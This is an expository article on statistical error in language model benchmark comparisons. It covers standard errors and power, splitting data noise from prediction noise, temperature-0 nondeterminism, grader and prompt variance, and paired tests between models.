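# Inference budgets and statistical power in language model comparisons

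## What a benchmark score estimates

A language model benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for grading the answers. A model's score is usually the share it gets right, and people compare these scores to rank and choose models. But the score is an estimate with some error, because the set is finite and a model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. When two models score a few points apart, that error alone may explain the gap. Using more questions and collecting more answers to each reduces the error but costs more money.

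Suppose two coding models each try the same 500 programming tasks once, and one solves 155 (31%) while the other solves 165 (33%). In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) give this pair of percentages as an example of a gain that one lucky run could produce. They also ran one unchanged coding system ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues with unit tests to check each repair, and its scores ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%.

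For the second model to be better, its ten-task lead would have to hold up on average if both models tried the same 500 tasks many times, or hold up on 500 other tasks of the same kind. The claim about other tasks is a different one and usually takes more evidence.

### From question to score

Evaluation software sends the model a question, and the model writes its answer in tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word or part of one. It normally draws each token at random from a list of weighted candidates, which is why a second answer to the same question can differ from the first. A grader then marks the answer, typically 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and the software averages the marks. With n questions and a mark s for each, the score is

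$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

If the model answers every question K times, each s is the average of K marks. In the coding example, n is 500 and K is 1.

The grader is nearly always a program. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers from 2018 to 2024 that each presented a benchmark. Of these, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching with a reference answer, and 17.1% used a language model as judge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026) describes automatic grading as often done by a language model. Consistent grading errors shift the score, and a standard error does not measure that shift.

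Providers charge by the token, usually more for output than for input. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and the customer pays for that too. An agent is a model that repeatedly issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. The scaffold is the software that gives it tools and returns the results to it. An agent run is one complete attempt at one task, and a full run is one pass through every task in the benchmark. Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens on 60,000 agent runs, or about 426,000 per run, so each additional full run of their 500 tasks took about 213 million tokens.

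Agent papers usually report pass@1, the probability that a single attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues write that most researchers estimate it by running the agent only once per task and reporting the fraction solved.

### The size of the error

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimated score and the value it estimates. For marks of 0 or 1, one answer per question and unrelated questions, it is

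$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}}$$

A model that scores 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. Halving the error takes four times as many questions, so with 400 questions it would be 2.5 points.

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it, here from 40.2% to 59.8%. The 95% means that if someone repeated the evaluation many times, each with new questions, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true value.

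The two coding models' scores each have a standard error of about 2.1 points, which gives intervals of 26.9% to 35.1% and 28.9% to 37.1%. These overlap heavily, but overlap is a crude guide because the difference between the scores has its own standard error. If the two errors are independent, that standard error is just under 3 points, so the observed 2-point gap is about 0.7 standard errors. A paired comparison, which subtracts the models' scores question by question, usually gives a smaller standard error. Clustering to account for related questions, such as several about one passage, usually increases it.

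At the usual 5% level, a difference is statistically significant when the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Two equally good models will produce such a gap, a false positive, 5% of the time. Power is the probability that the test detects a real difference of a stated size rather than missing it. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two dialogue systems, where 65% of all people prefer the second. A test with a sample of 100 people detects that preference more than 80% of the time, but with 25 people it does so only about 30% of the time.

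The samples of 25 that reach significance also exaggerate the preference on average, because they are the ones in which it happened to look strong. Some significant results from low-powered experiments even point in the wrong direction. A significant gap on a small benchmark is therefore poor evidence of the true gap's size, and Card and colleagues warn against using the observed gap to calculate the experiment's power afterwards.

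The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that an evaluation can detect with a chosen power. At the conventional power of 80%, it is roughly 2.8 standard errors of the difference. For an unpaired comparison of two models that each attempt 500 tasks once, that is about 8 points. Such a comparison would miss a true advantage of 5 points more than half the time, and one of 2 points about nine times in ten.

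### These questions, or questions like them

The "true value" could be either of two quantities that Keller and colleagues distinguish in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance on all the potential questions similar to them.

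The choice decides which noise counts. If the claim concerns these 500 tasks and no others, the only uncertainty is that the same model answers the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise. If the claim concerns ability at such tasks in general, there is also data noise: the benchmark holds these questions and not other, equally good ones. (A comparison of two training methods brings in yet another source, the training seed, which is the random starting point of a training run. A new seed gives a different model from the same recipe.)

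Wang gives an example of data noise without prediction noise. Two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and each always gives the same answers. One gets 50 right and the other 52, so the second is definitely better on these 100 questions. But the number correct has a standard deviation of 5 across different draws of 100 questions, so a lead of 2 is almost no evidence that the second model would do better on a new set.

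In the coding example, the agent that scored between 28.8% and 32.4% had a standard deviation of 1.0 point across full runs. On a normal approximation, two single runs of this agent would differ by 2 points or more about 16% of the time. With another scaffold, the same model had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which raises that probability to about 35%. A single-run result of 31% against 33% is therefore weak evidence even for the narrow claim about these 500 tasks. If each model were run ten times and both varied by 1.0 point between runs, the error of the difference on these tasks would fall to about 0.45 points, and a 2-point lead would be strong evidence for that claim. The repeats would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of those 500 tasks.

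According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes work by Keller and colleagues, the simple standard error formula, applied to one answer per question, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. In NIST's comparison of models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, and both results can be correct.

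Statisticians disagree about when the narrow claim is worth making. Wang allows it only in special cases, such as a driving test whose questions are public, or a list of open problems that matter in themselves. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) treats the fixed set as the proper target more broadly, both for reporting results on a published benchmark and for comparing two models on the same problems. A repeat of the evaluation would use the same problems, so on this view their varying difficulty is not sampling noise. That is sound as long as the conclusion is also limited to those problems. The smaller error bar is enough to claim that Model B solves more of SWE-bench Verified, but most readers of a leaderboard conclude that Model B is the better programmer, which requires the larger error bar.

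*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark with 100 tasks and five runs per model on nearly all of them, avoids the ambiguity by reporting two intervals. The headline interval covers the sampling of tasks. The other covers run-to-run variation, so that readers can compare the benchmark with other agent benchmarks that publish only a run-to-run interval.

Standard errors are usually calculated as if the questions had been drawn at random from the wider population, but often they weren't. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used random sampling, even as one method among several. Another 12.3% used only data that was readily available. A standard error measures only the variation expected from random sampling. If a benchmark consists mostly of easy bugs from popular Python libraries, the interval around its score doesn't reflect the risk that the score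 won't carry over to other software.

### How the field came to error bars

Card and colleagues raised the question of statistical power in natural language processing (NLP) in 2020, before chat models, when researchers competed on suites of language-understanding tests such as GLUE. They gathered 119 accuracy comparisons from 14 papers and estimated how often a new model and the previous best would agree on a question. They used these estimates to calculate the minimum detectable effect for each test set at 80% power, then compared it with the average gain in papers that claimed a new record.

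| Test set | Questions | Minimum detectable effect (points) | Average reported gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| MNLI (matched) | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest test sets, the typical claimed improvement was well below what the test could reliably detect. Detection also depends on how accurate the models are. SST-2 is barely larger than MRPC but detects smaller differences, because its best model already scored 97.2%, against 92.0% on MRPC, and two models that are nearly always right disagree on few questions. Most of the papers had reported no significance test, so Card and colleagues estimated what such tests would have shown. By that estimate, only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power, and about 51% would have been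 significant. These are predictions from a regression, since most of the original outputs were unavailable, but the shortfalls on the small sets are too large to depend on the regression's details.

The systems of that period were mainly classifiers, which give one best answer, so data noise was most of the problem. Models that sample their answers added prediction noise. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) applied standard statistical tools from experimental science to language model evaluations. He treats the questions as a random draw from a hypothetical, infinite population. From this assumption he derives standard errors, paired comparisons and a formula for the number of questions an evaluation needs. At the time, he found error bars "noticeably absent" from question-and-answer evaluations. The report on Meta's Llama 3 models was a recent exception, but he judged some of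 its intervals too narrow and others too wide.

In the best available count of current practice, Bean and colleagues found that 16.0% of their 445 papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Their review stops at 2024 and covers only papers at leading conferences, so it does not show how AI companies report scores at product launches. For agents, Bjarnason and colleagues call one run per task standard practice in papers, model releases and leaderboards, though they give no tally. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business software, also treats single-run reporting as common and gives an example of the variation it can hide. On one expense-reimbursement task, the same Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. That task was picked because the difference was dramatic, and an average over many tasks varies far less.

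Even a large benchmark can leave gaps between models that are not statistically significant. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed the published scores of nine models from 2024 and earlier on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions. Of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, three (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not significant after correction for the 36 possible pairwise comparisons. The analysis used only overall percentages, because nobody had published which questions each model got right. With those records, a paired comparison of the models' answers to each question might have shown some of the three gaps to be significant.

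## Noise from the questions and noise from the answers

Adding questions reduces both data noise and prediction noise, but sampling more answers to the same questions reduces only prediction noise. Repeating an evaluation therefore helps more when prediction noise is a larger share of the total.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose a model answers question i correctly with probability x. Its score on a single attempt is x plus the luck of that attempt. For a question with x = 0.7, the luck is +0.3 when the answer is right and −0.7 when it is wrong. The luck averages zero over many attempts, and its variance is x(1 − x) = 0.21.

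Because the luck averages zero on every question, it is uncorrelated with how hard the questions are, and the two variances simply add. This is the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathrm{E}[x(1-x)]$$

The first term is the data variance, and the second is the prediction variance. Averaging K answers per question divides the second term by K, and averaging over n questions divides everything by n:

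$$SE^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathrm{E}[x(1-x)]}{K}\right)$$

For marks of 0 or 1, the variances from data noise and prediction noise always add up to p(1 − p), where p is the model's average accuracy. Models with the same score can therefore have very different amounts of each. Suppose a model scores 50% on 100 questions. If it always gets the same half right, all of the variance is data noise. If it has a 50% chance of getting each question right, all of it is prediction noise. With one answer per question, the standard error is 5 points in both cases, and the marks are not enough to distinguish them. With ten answers per question, it is still 5 points in the first case but 1.6 in the second.

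NIST found a milder version of this contrast in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent across repeated attempts at a question, but their accuracy varied more between questions. Repeated answers would therefore help more on Formal Fallacies. NIST separated the two kinds of variation with a generalized linear mixed model, a regression that estimates a difficulty for each question and an ability for each model. This method also gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

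### Diminishing returns from repeated answers

Miller works through the case of success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The data variance is then 1/12 and the average prediction variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. With K answers per question, the total becomes 1/12 + 1/(6K), which is the single-answer variance multiplied by (1 + 2/K)/3.

| Answers per question (K) | Variance relative to K = 1 | Standard error with 100 questions (points) |
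|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 0.44 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 3.2 |
| No limit | 0.33 | 2.9 |

A second answer to each question removes a third of the original variance, and further answers can remove at most another third. The remaining third is the data variance, which can be excluded only if the claim is limited to these 100 questions.

A common mistake is to treat all the answers as independent. Ten answers to each of 100 questions give 1,000 marks, and the single-answer formula with n = 1,000 gives a standard error of 1.6 points, half the correct figure of 3.2. The right procedure is to average the marks for each question first, then calculate the standard error from the 100 averages.

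Evenly spread difficulty is only a convenient assumption. On the benchmarks that Wang examined, success probabilities often bunch near 0 and 1, and a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution fits them well. Under that distribution, the data variance and the prediction variance of a single model's score are equal, so repeated answers can at most halve the total variance. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) extends this kind of modelling by fitting a mixture of beta distributions to five attempts per task, and its estimates closely follow a reference based on 80 attempts.

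### How large each part is in practice

Repeated answers to each question help more when comparing two models than when scoring one. In a paired comparison, much of the data noise cancels out of the score differences, because questions that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other. Each model's answers vary independently, however, so their prediction variances add instead of cancelling.

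Wang measured both kinds of noise in these differences for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that prediction noise is typically larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, he had about 1,000 answers per question from each model. The standard error from data noise there was typically less than half of that from prediction noise, so averaging away all the prediction noise would typically cut the total standard error by more than 55%. The imbalance was greater between two training runs started from the same checkpoint. On SWE-bench Verified, their data noise was about a sixth of their prediction noise, and Wang calculates that averaging 36 answers per question would reduce the standard error to about a quarter of its value with one answer per question.

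The total noise was easier to predict than its split between data noise and prediction noise. For two models with similar accuracy p that answer each question once, the variance of the difference was usually close to p(1 − p). This held at both temperatures Wang compared on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Temperature controls how strongly the random draw favours the most likely tokens. Most of the noise was data noise at 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, but the total was about the same. Lowering the temperature would make results look more stable across reruns, but a single run would be no better as evidence about other questions.

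The pattern has exceptions. On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, models that score near chance are mostly guessing, and the noise in their differences is closer to what independent answers would produce. Two results on SWE-bench Verified departed from the trend because the system behind them, SWE-Fixer, used a deterministic filter where others would draw a new answer from the model. Llama models run on vLLM, an inference program, showed unexpectedly little prediction noise and correspondingly more data noise, and Wang suspects faulty settings. All his data come from tests scored for correctness, so the pattern may not hold for other kinds of evaluation. He also did not correct for related questions, which could make the data noise considerably larger on some benchmarks.

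Averaging also means that the evaluation measures how often a single answer is right. Wang gives the example of one model that is right 60% of the time on every question and another that is right 90% of the time. If each model could answer many times and submit its most common answer, both would score close to 100%. A user who can take a vote among answers therefore has little reason to prefer the second model, except that it needs fewer answers.

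### Estimating prediction noise

Running the whole benchmark only a few times and taking the standard deviation of the scores gives a very imprecise measure of prediction noise. Wang simulated 100 questions, each with a 50% chance of a correct answer, and drew five answers to each. He then estimated the variance of a full-run score in two ways: directly from the five full-run scores, and by averaging the variance among the five answers to each question and dividing by 100. Both methods are right on average, but over 10,000 repetitions the variance of the first estimate was about 500 times that of the second.

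The true standard deviation of a full-run score in this simulation is 5 points. In 95% of cases, an estimate from five full runs would fall between about 1.7 and 8.3 points, while the question-level estimate would fall between about 4.8 and 5.2. The question-level estimate is more precise because it measures the spread of answers 100 separate times, while the full-run estimate uses only five scores. Its advantage is smaller on easier questions. If the model had a 90% chance of answering each one correctly, the factor of 500 would fall to about 33.

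Bjarnason and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.0 point over ten full runs of one coding agent, but even ten runs are compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.8 points. Question-level results would narrow that range without further runs, but only because the random variation in repeated answers is independent from one question to the next. This is not true of variation between training seeds, since a new seed changes the model on every question at once.

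Data noise is harder to estimate. The averages for different questions vary partly because the questions differ in difficulty and partly because each average still contains some prediction noise. To isolate the data variance, an evaluator must subtract the prediction variance divided by K, the number of answers per question. Wang tested this on MATH500 with five answers per question. Without the subtraction, his estimate of the data variance between two models was off by about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions, because the remaining prediction noise inflates every question's contribution. With one answer per question, an evaluator can't separate the two variances, but the ordinary standard error already includes both.

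### Why temperature 0 is no cure

At temperature 0 the model picks the most likely token at every step, so in principle it always gives the same answer and prediction noise disappears. Miller advises against using temperature 0 to make scores more precise. In his example, the model answers true-or-false questions with one token, and its success probabilities at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, it always gets a question right if that probability was above one half and always gets it wrong otherwise, which triples the data variance from 1/12 to 1/4.

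The total variance of a single answer at temperature 1 was already 1/4, so an evaluator who asks each question once gains nothing from the change. An evaluator who planned to ask each question several times can no longer reduce the error by averaging the answers.

Lowering the temperature can also change the score. In Miller's second example, the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, so it scores 66.7% at temperature 1. At temperature 0 it scores 75%, because its chance is above one half on three quarters of the questions. If people will use the model at temperature 1, the 75% overstates the accuracy they will get.

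In practice, temperature 0 often fails to make answers repeatable. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. In standard floating-point arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the changing order to the load on the server. A server processes requests from several customers together in a batch and may split up its sums differently when the batch size changes, so other customers' traffic can alter the rounding in the evaluator's request.

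Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, and *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the same explanation. Thinking Machines Lab disputes it because repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results every time, and because the operations that could make the order unpredictable are absent when a typical model generates text. In both accounts, rounding is the root cause and batch size matters.

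A tiny rounding difference can change which token a model picks when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one hardware setup, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% on another. The two answers diverged from that word on. Reasoning models are especially sensitive to this because they write thousands of tokens, and the top two candidates are often close.

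Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 setups, which combined two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. They compared BF16, a common 16-bit number format, with the more precise 32-bit FP32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy, in points, across the 12 setups on MATH500 and AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
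|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The first two are reasoning models. If each of the 30 AIME problems had a 50% chance of being solved, ordinary random sampling would give a standard deviation of 9.1 points, so in the worst case temperature 0 removed almost none of the prediction noise. That case comes from 12 scores on a very small benchmark, and the 500-question results are a better guide to the usual size of the effect. Even so, with BF16, more than 90% of the first model's MATH500 answers diverged at some point between setups, compared with 2.2% with FP32. Agents also diverge at temperature 0, since one changed token can lead to a different command.

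People who run a model themselves can use more memory or time to make its results more repeatable, an option that customers of a commercial service usually lack. Running the model in FP32 doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues' compromise, which stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32, needs 34% less memory than full FP32. Thinking Machines Lab wrote GPU programs whose results don't depend on batch size. These programs slow matrix multiplication by about 20%, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), and their results can still differ between types of GPU.

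Repeatable answers are useful for finding bugs, but they don't make a score more precise. If a rounding error could tip an answer either way, a deterministic setup just produces the same one of the two answers every time. Yuan and colleagues recommend random sampling with several answers per question for anyone whose budget allows it, and FP32 for those who can run the model only once at temperature 0.

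### Reading the probabilities directly

For some tests, an evaluator can eliminate prediction noise without changing the temperature. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token, the software can read the probability of the correct option instead of sampling an answer. A model that gives the correct option a 70% probability then scores 0.7 on that question, whereas a sampled answer would score 1 or 0.

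Scoring each question by the probability the model assigns to the correct answer is equivalent to averaging an unlimited number of sampled answers, and it takes only one call to the model per question. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, this reduces the standard error on 100 questions from 5.0 to 2.9 points.

The method works only if the model answers without writing any reasoning first. Otherwise, the probability of the final token depends on the reasoning, which varies between attempts. The evaluator also needs access to the token probabilities. For reasoning models and agents, sampling several answers to each question remains the practical way to reduce prediction noise.

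### Prompt wording and automated graders

So far the prompt and the grader have stayed the same, but equally reasonable choices could have given a different score. Adding more questions doesn't remove this error. If switching between reasonable graders typically moves a score by 3 points, a study with a single grader has an error of about 3 points even with a million questions.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimates these contributions by running a small pilot with several prompts and several language models as graders. In his tests on safety and political ideology, standard errors that ignored those choices were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. The correct error bars were thus about two to three times as wide. (Other papers cite the gap as 40% to 60%, among them Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated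 Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, but the current version of Messing's paper gives the higher range.)

His safety test used three language models to grade 141 model responses from AILuminate, a benchmark of whether models respond safely to hazardous requests. Differences between graders, including their disagreements over particular responses and their reactions to prompt wording, made up 73% of the variance of the average score. Prompt wording alone and repeated grading with identical settings each contributed less than 0.5%. Using three graders and three prompts instead of one of each cut the projected standard error by 49% but took nine times as many grading calls. Increasing to five prompts and eight repetitions took 120 times as many calls as the original setup and cut the error by only another 5%.

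On MMLU, which uses an answer key instead of a grader, about 80% of the variance came from the questions and 2.7% from the prompt. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings of the prompt. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the software cut off many responses before they reached an answer. Messing excluded that wording, but the prompt's share of the variance would have risen to 70% if he had marked those responses wrong. Much of the apparent sensitivity to wording can therefore be a failure to extract the answer, which an evaluator can find by reading a few transcripts.

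A larger sample can make an error bar less likely to contain the true value if the error bar leaves out the choice of grader and prompt. Messing used language models to judge matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' responses. He took the average over all his graders and prompts as the true value. With 2,000 matches, nominal 95% intervals based on one grader and one prompt contained that value only 78% of the time. The extra matches had narrowed the interval around that grader's average, which differed slightly from the true value.

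Graders' errors can also be biased in one direction, which a standard error doesn't capture. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that prestige cues in a text shifted language models' ratings by 12 to 13 points. Averaging over several graders helps if they err in different directions, but not if they all favour prestigious names. Detecting a shared bias requires checking the ratings against human labels or known answers.

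Kaplan and Messing reach seemingly opposite conclusions about graders because they estimate different things. Messing estimates the score of a single system, which a strict grader lowers. Kaplan measured how fine-tuning changed the behaviour of two small open-weight models, using the same grader before and after. A grader that is equally strict with both versions of a model leaves the difference between them unchanged. Most of the noise in his study came from the models' own variability, so he recommends more questions over a better grader. A grader that favours one model's style would still distort a comparison between two different models, and Messing's method doesn't currently measure that favouritism.

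## Error bars for a difference between two models

When two models answer the same benchmark questions, some of the random variation in their scores is shared, because the same questions tend to be hard for both. This shared variation cancels when an evaluator subtracts one score from the other. An error bar that treats the scores as independent still includes it, so the bar is usually too wide.

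### Subtracting question by question

For independent scores, the squared standard errors add:

$$SE_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

This is the right formula when the models answered different questions, and the only usable one when nothing but the two overall percentages is public. If both models answered the same n questions and the individual marks are available, the evaluator can take the difference d between the two marks on each question and treat those differences as the data:

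$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(d)}{n}}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(d) = \mathrm{Var}(s_A) + \mathrm{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_A, s_B)$$

The average difference is the same either way. Only the standard error changes, and it shrinks when the covariance is positive, that is, when the models tend to get the same questions right.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
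|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Difference d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

In this made-up example, the variances of the two rows of marks are 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the unpaired standard error is √(0.45 / 10) = 0.212, or 21.2 points. For the paired standard error, the squared differences average 0.3, and subtracting the square of the average difference leaves a variance of 0.3 − 0.01 = 0.29. This gives √(0.29 / 10) = 0.170, or 17.0 points. The paired error is smaller because the two models' marks have a positive covariance. Both models were right on half the questions, compared with 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 expected by chance, so the covariance is 0.5 − 0.42 = 0.08. Subtracting twice the covariance from the summed variances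 gives the same 0.45 − 0.16 = 0.29. (Dividing by n − 1 instead of n, as Miller does, gives a paired standard error of 18.0 points here, but makes almost no difference with several hundred questions.) A 10-point gap is far from significant by either formula, and with ten questions an evaluator would need an exact test anyway.

When marks are 0 or 1, the paired variance depends only on the questions where the models disagree. If A alone is right on W_A questions and B alone on W_B, then for a small gap, as Wang shows, the number of standard errors between the models is about

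$$z = \frac{W_A - W_B}{\sqrt{W_A + W_B}}$$

Suppose A wins 60 questions out of 1,000, B wins 40, and they tie on the rest. The gap is 2 points and z is 20/√100 = 2.0, just above the 1.96 needed for significance. If A wins 160 and B wins 140, the gap is still 2 points, but z is only 1.2. Wang derives almost the same z from the sign test, which treats each disagreement as a coin toss, and from the bootstrap, which resamples the questions. On a large benchmark, the choice of method hardly matters. The evalci library by Chandrahas runs several such tests on a table of scores, including McNemar's, the standard test for paired right-or-wrong results.

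### Overlapping intervals

Readers often compare two models by checking whether their 95% intervals overlap, but this check can miss significant differences. If both scores have a standard error of 2 points, the intervals separate only when the gap reaches 2 × 1.96 × 2 = 7.8 points. In an unpaired test, a gap of 1.96 × √2 × 2 = 5.5 points is already significant. If the models' per-question marks have a correlation of 0.5, the paired standard error of the difference is 2 points, and a gap of 3.9 points is enough, half of what the overlap check requires.

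Course notes from the University of Edinburgh describe an extreme example in which method A's loss (a measure of error) is exactly 0.1 lower than method B's on every one of 1,000 test cases. The standard error of each method's average loss could still be 0.5, so the two intervals would overlap almost completely. A is clearly better, even though the estimate of each method's own average loss is imprecise.

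The standard error of a difference can't exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors, so confidence intervals that don't overlap do indicate a significant difference, provided that the evaluator calculated them correctly.

Leaderboards usually print one interval per model, but no single interval suits every comparison. Two variants of the same model may agree on nearly all questions, so a small gap between them can be significant. A third model with the same score as one variant may disagree with both on many questions, so an equally small gap between it and the other variant may not be significant. Wang recommends that benchmark maintainers publish each model's score on every question, so that anyone can calculate the error of the difference between any two models.

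### How much pairing saves

When the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of r, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − r. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models on popular benchmarks, so pairing would reduce the standard error by 16% to 45% without requiring more answers.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured how much pairing reduces variance in 40 comparisons among five open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The unpaired variance was typically about 2.15 times the paired variance, with a range of 1.33 to 5.39. In one comparison, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differed by 0.46 points on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Because the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.81, the difference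 was almost exactly at the threshold of significance in a paired test. In an unpaired test, it would have been less than one standard error.

Pairing sometimes changes little. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The models scored between 24% and 29%. Pairing reduced the standard error of a difference from about 1.6 points to 1.3, but five of the 15 pairs differed significantly with or without it.

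The saving is largest when the evaluator also averages several answers per question. Wang gives approximate figures for two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval.

| Test | Standard error of the difference (points) | Gap needed for p = 0.05 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, answers averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, answers averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

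Pairing or averaging alone cuts the required gap by about 30%, while doing both cuts it by 65% to 80%, because they remove different noise. In Wang's model of question difficulty, data noise and prediction noise each make up about half of the unpaired variance. Pairing removes most of the data noise and averaging removes the prediction noise, so either step alone leaves about half of the variance.

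The right-hand column gives the smallest observed gap that would be statistically significant. A true advantage of exactly that size would reach significance only about half the time. The Llama 3 report gave unpaired intervals of about 7 points on either side of each score. Wang points out that a reader using those intervals would need a gap of about 10 points for significance, which many of the report's comparisons don't reach.

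Wang compared two training runs on SWE-bench Verified. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference between them. A paired analysis with one answer per task gave a z of 1.7, short of significance. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised z to 3.5.

### A rule of thumb and a correction

Wang finds that the paired variance is usually close to p(1 − p) for two models with similar accuracy p. The unpaired variance is 2p(1 − p), so pairing typically halves it and makes the standard error of the difference about equal to that of a single score. Readers can use this rule of thumb to estimate the error from published percentages alone. For the two coding models that solved 31% and 33% of 500 tasks, the rule gives a standard error of 2.1 points instead of the unpaired 3, so the 2-point gap is still only about one standard error.

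The rule follows if we assume that both models have the same probability u of answering a given question correctly, and that u follows the Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution across questions. Two independent answers to a question then differ in correctness with probability 2u(1 − u). The average of u(1 − u) across questions is p(1 − p)/2, so the average probability that the answers differ is p(1 − p).

The rule understates the variance for models that are mostly guessing, where the true value is closer to 2p(1 − p). Wang also reports departures from the rule at low temperature when models write out their reasoning. For very similar models, the rule overstates the variance. It corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, but Kotawala found correlations from 0.45 to 0.99 between neighbours in the top ten of an MMLU-Pro leaderboard. At 0.99, the rule overstates the standard error about sevenfold. Calculating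 the paired variance directly is better when the marks for each question are available.

One published figure understates the benefit of pairing. Miller considers two models whose success probabilities each have a variance of 1/12 across questions and a correlation of 0.5, with no prediction noise. He gives the paired variance as 1/9. His own formula gives

$$\frac{1}{12} + \frac{1}{12} - 2 \times 0.5 \times \frac{1}{12} = \frac{1}{12}$$

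The unpaired variance is 1/6, so pairing halves it. A value of 1/9 would mean a reduction of only one third, which would be correct if the correlation were 1/3. Miller also uses 1/9 in his sample-size examples, so the error affects them. As of February 2026, the paper's public record listed only the original version from November 2024, with no correction.

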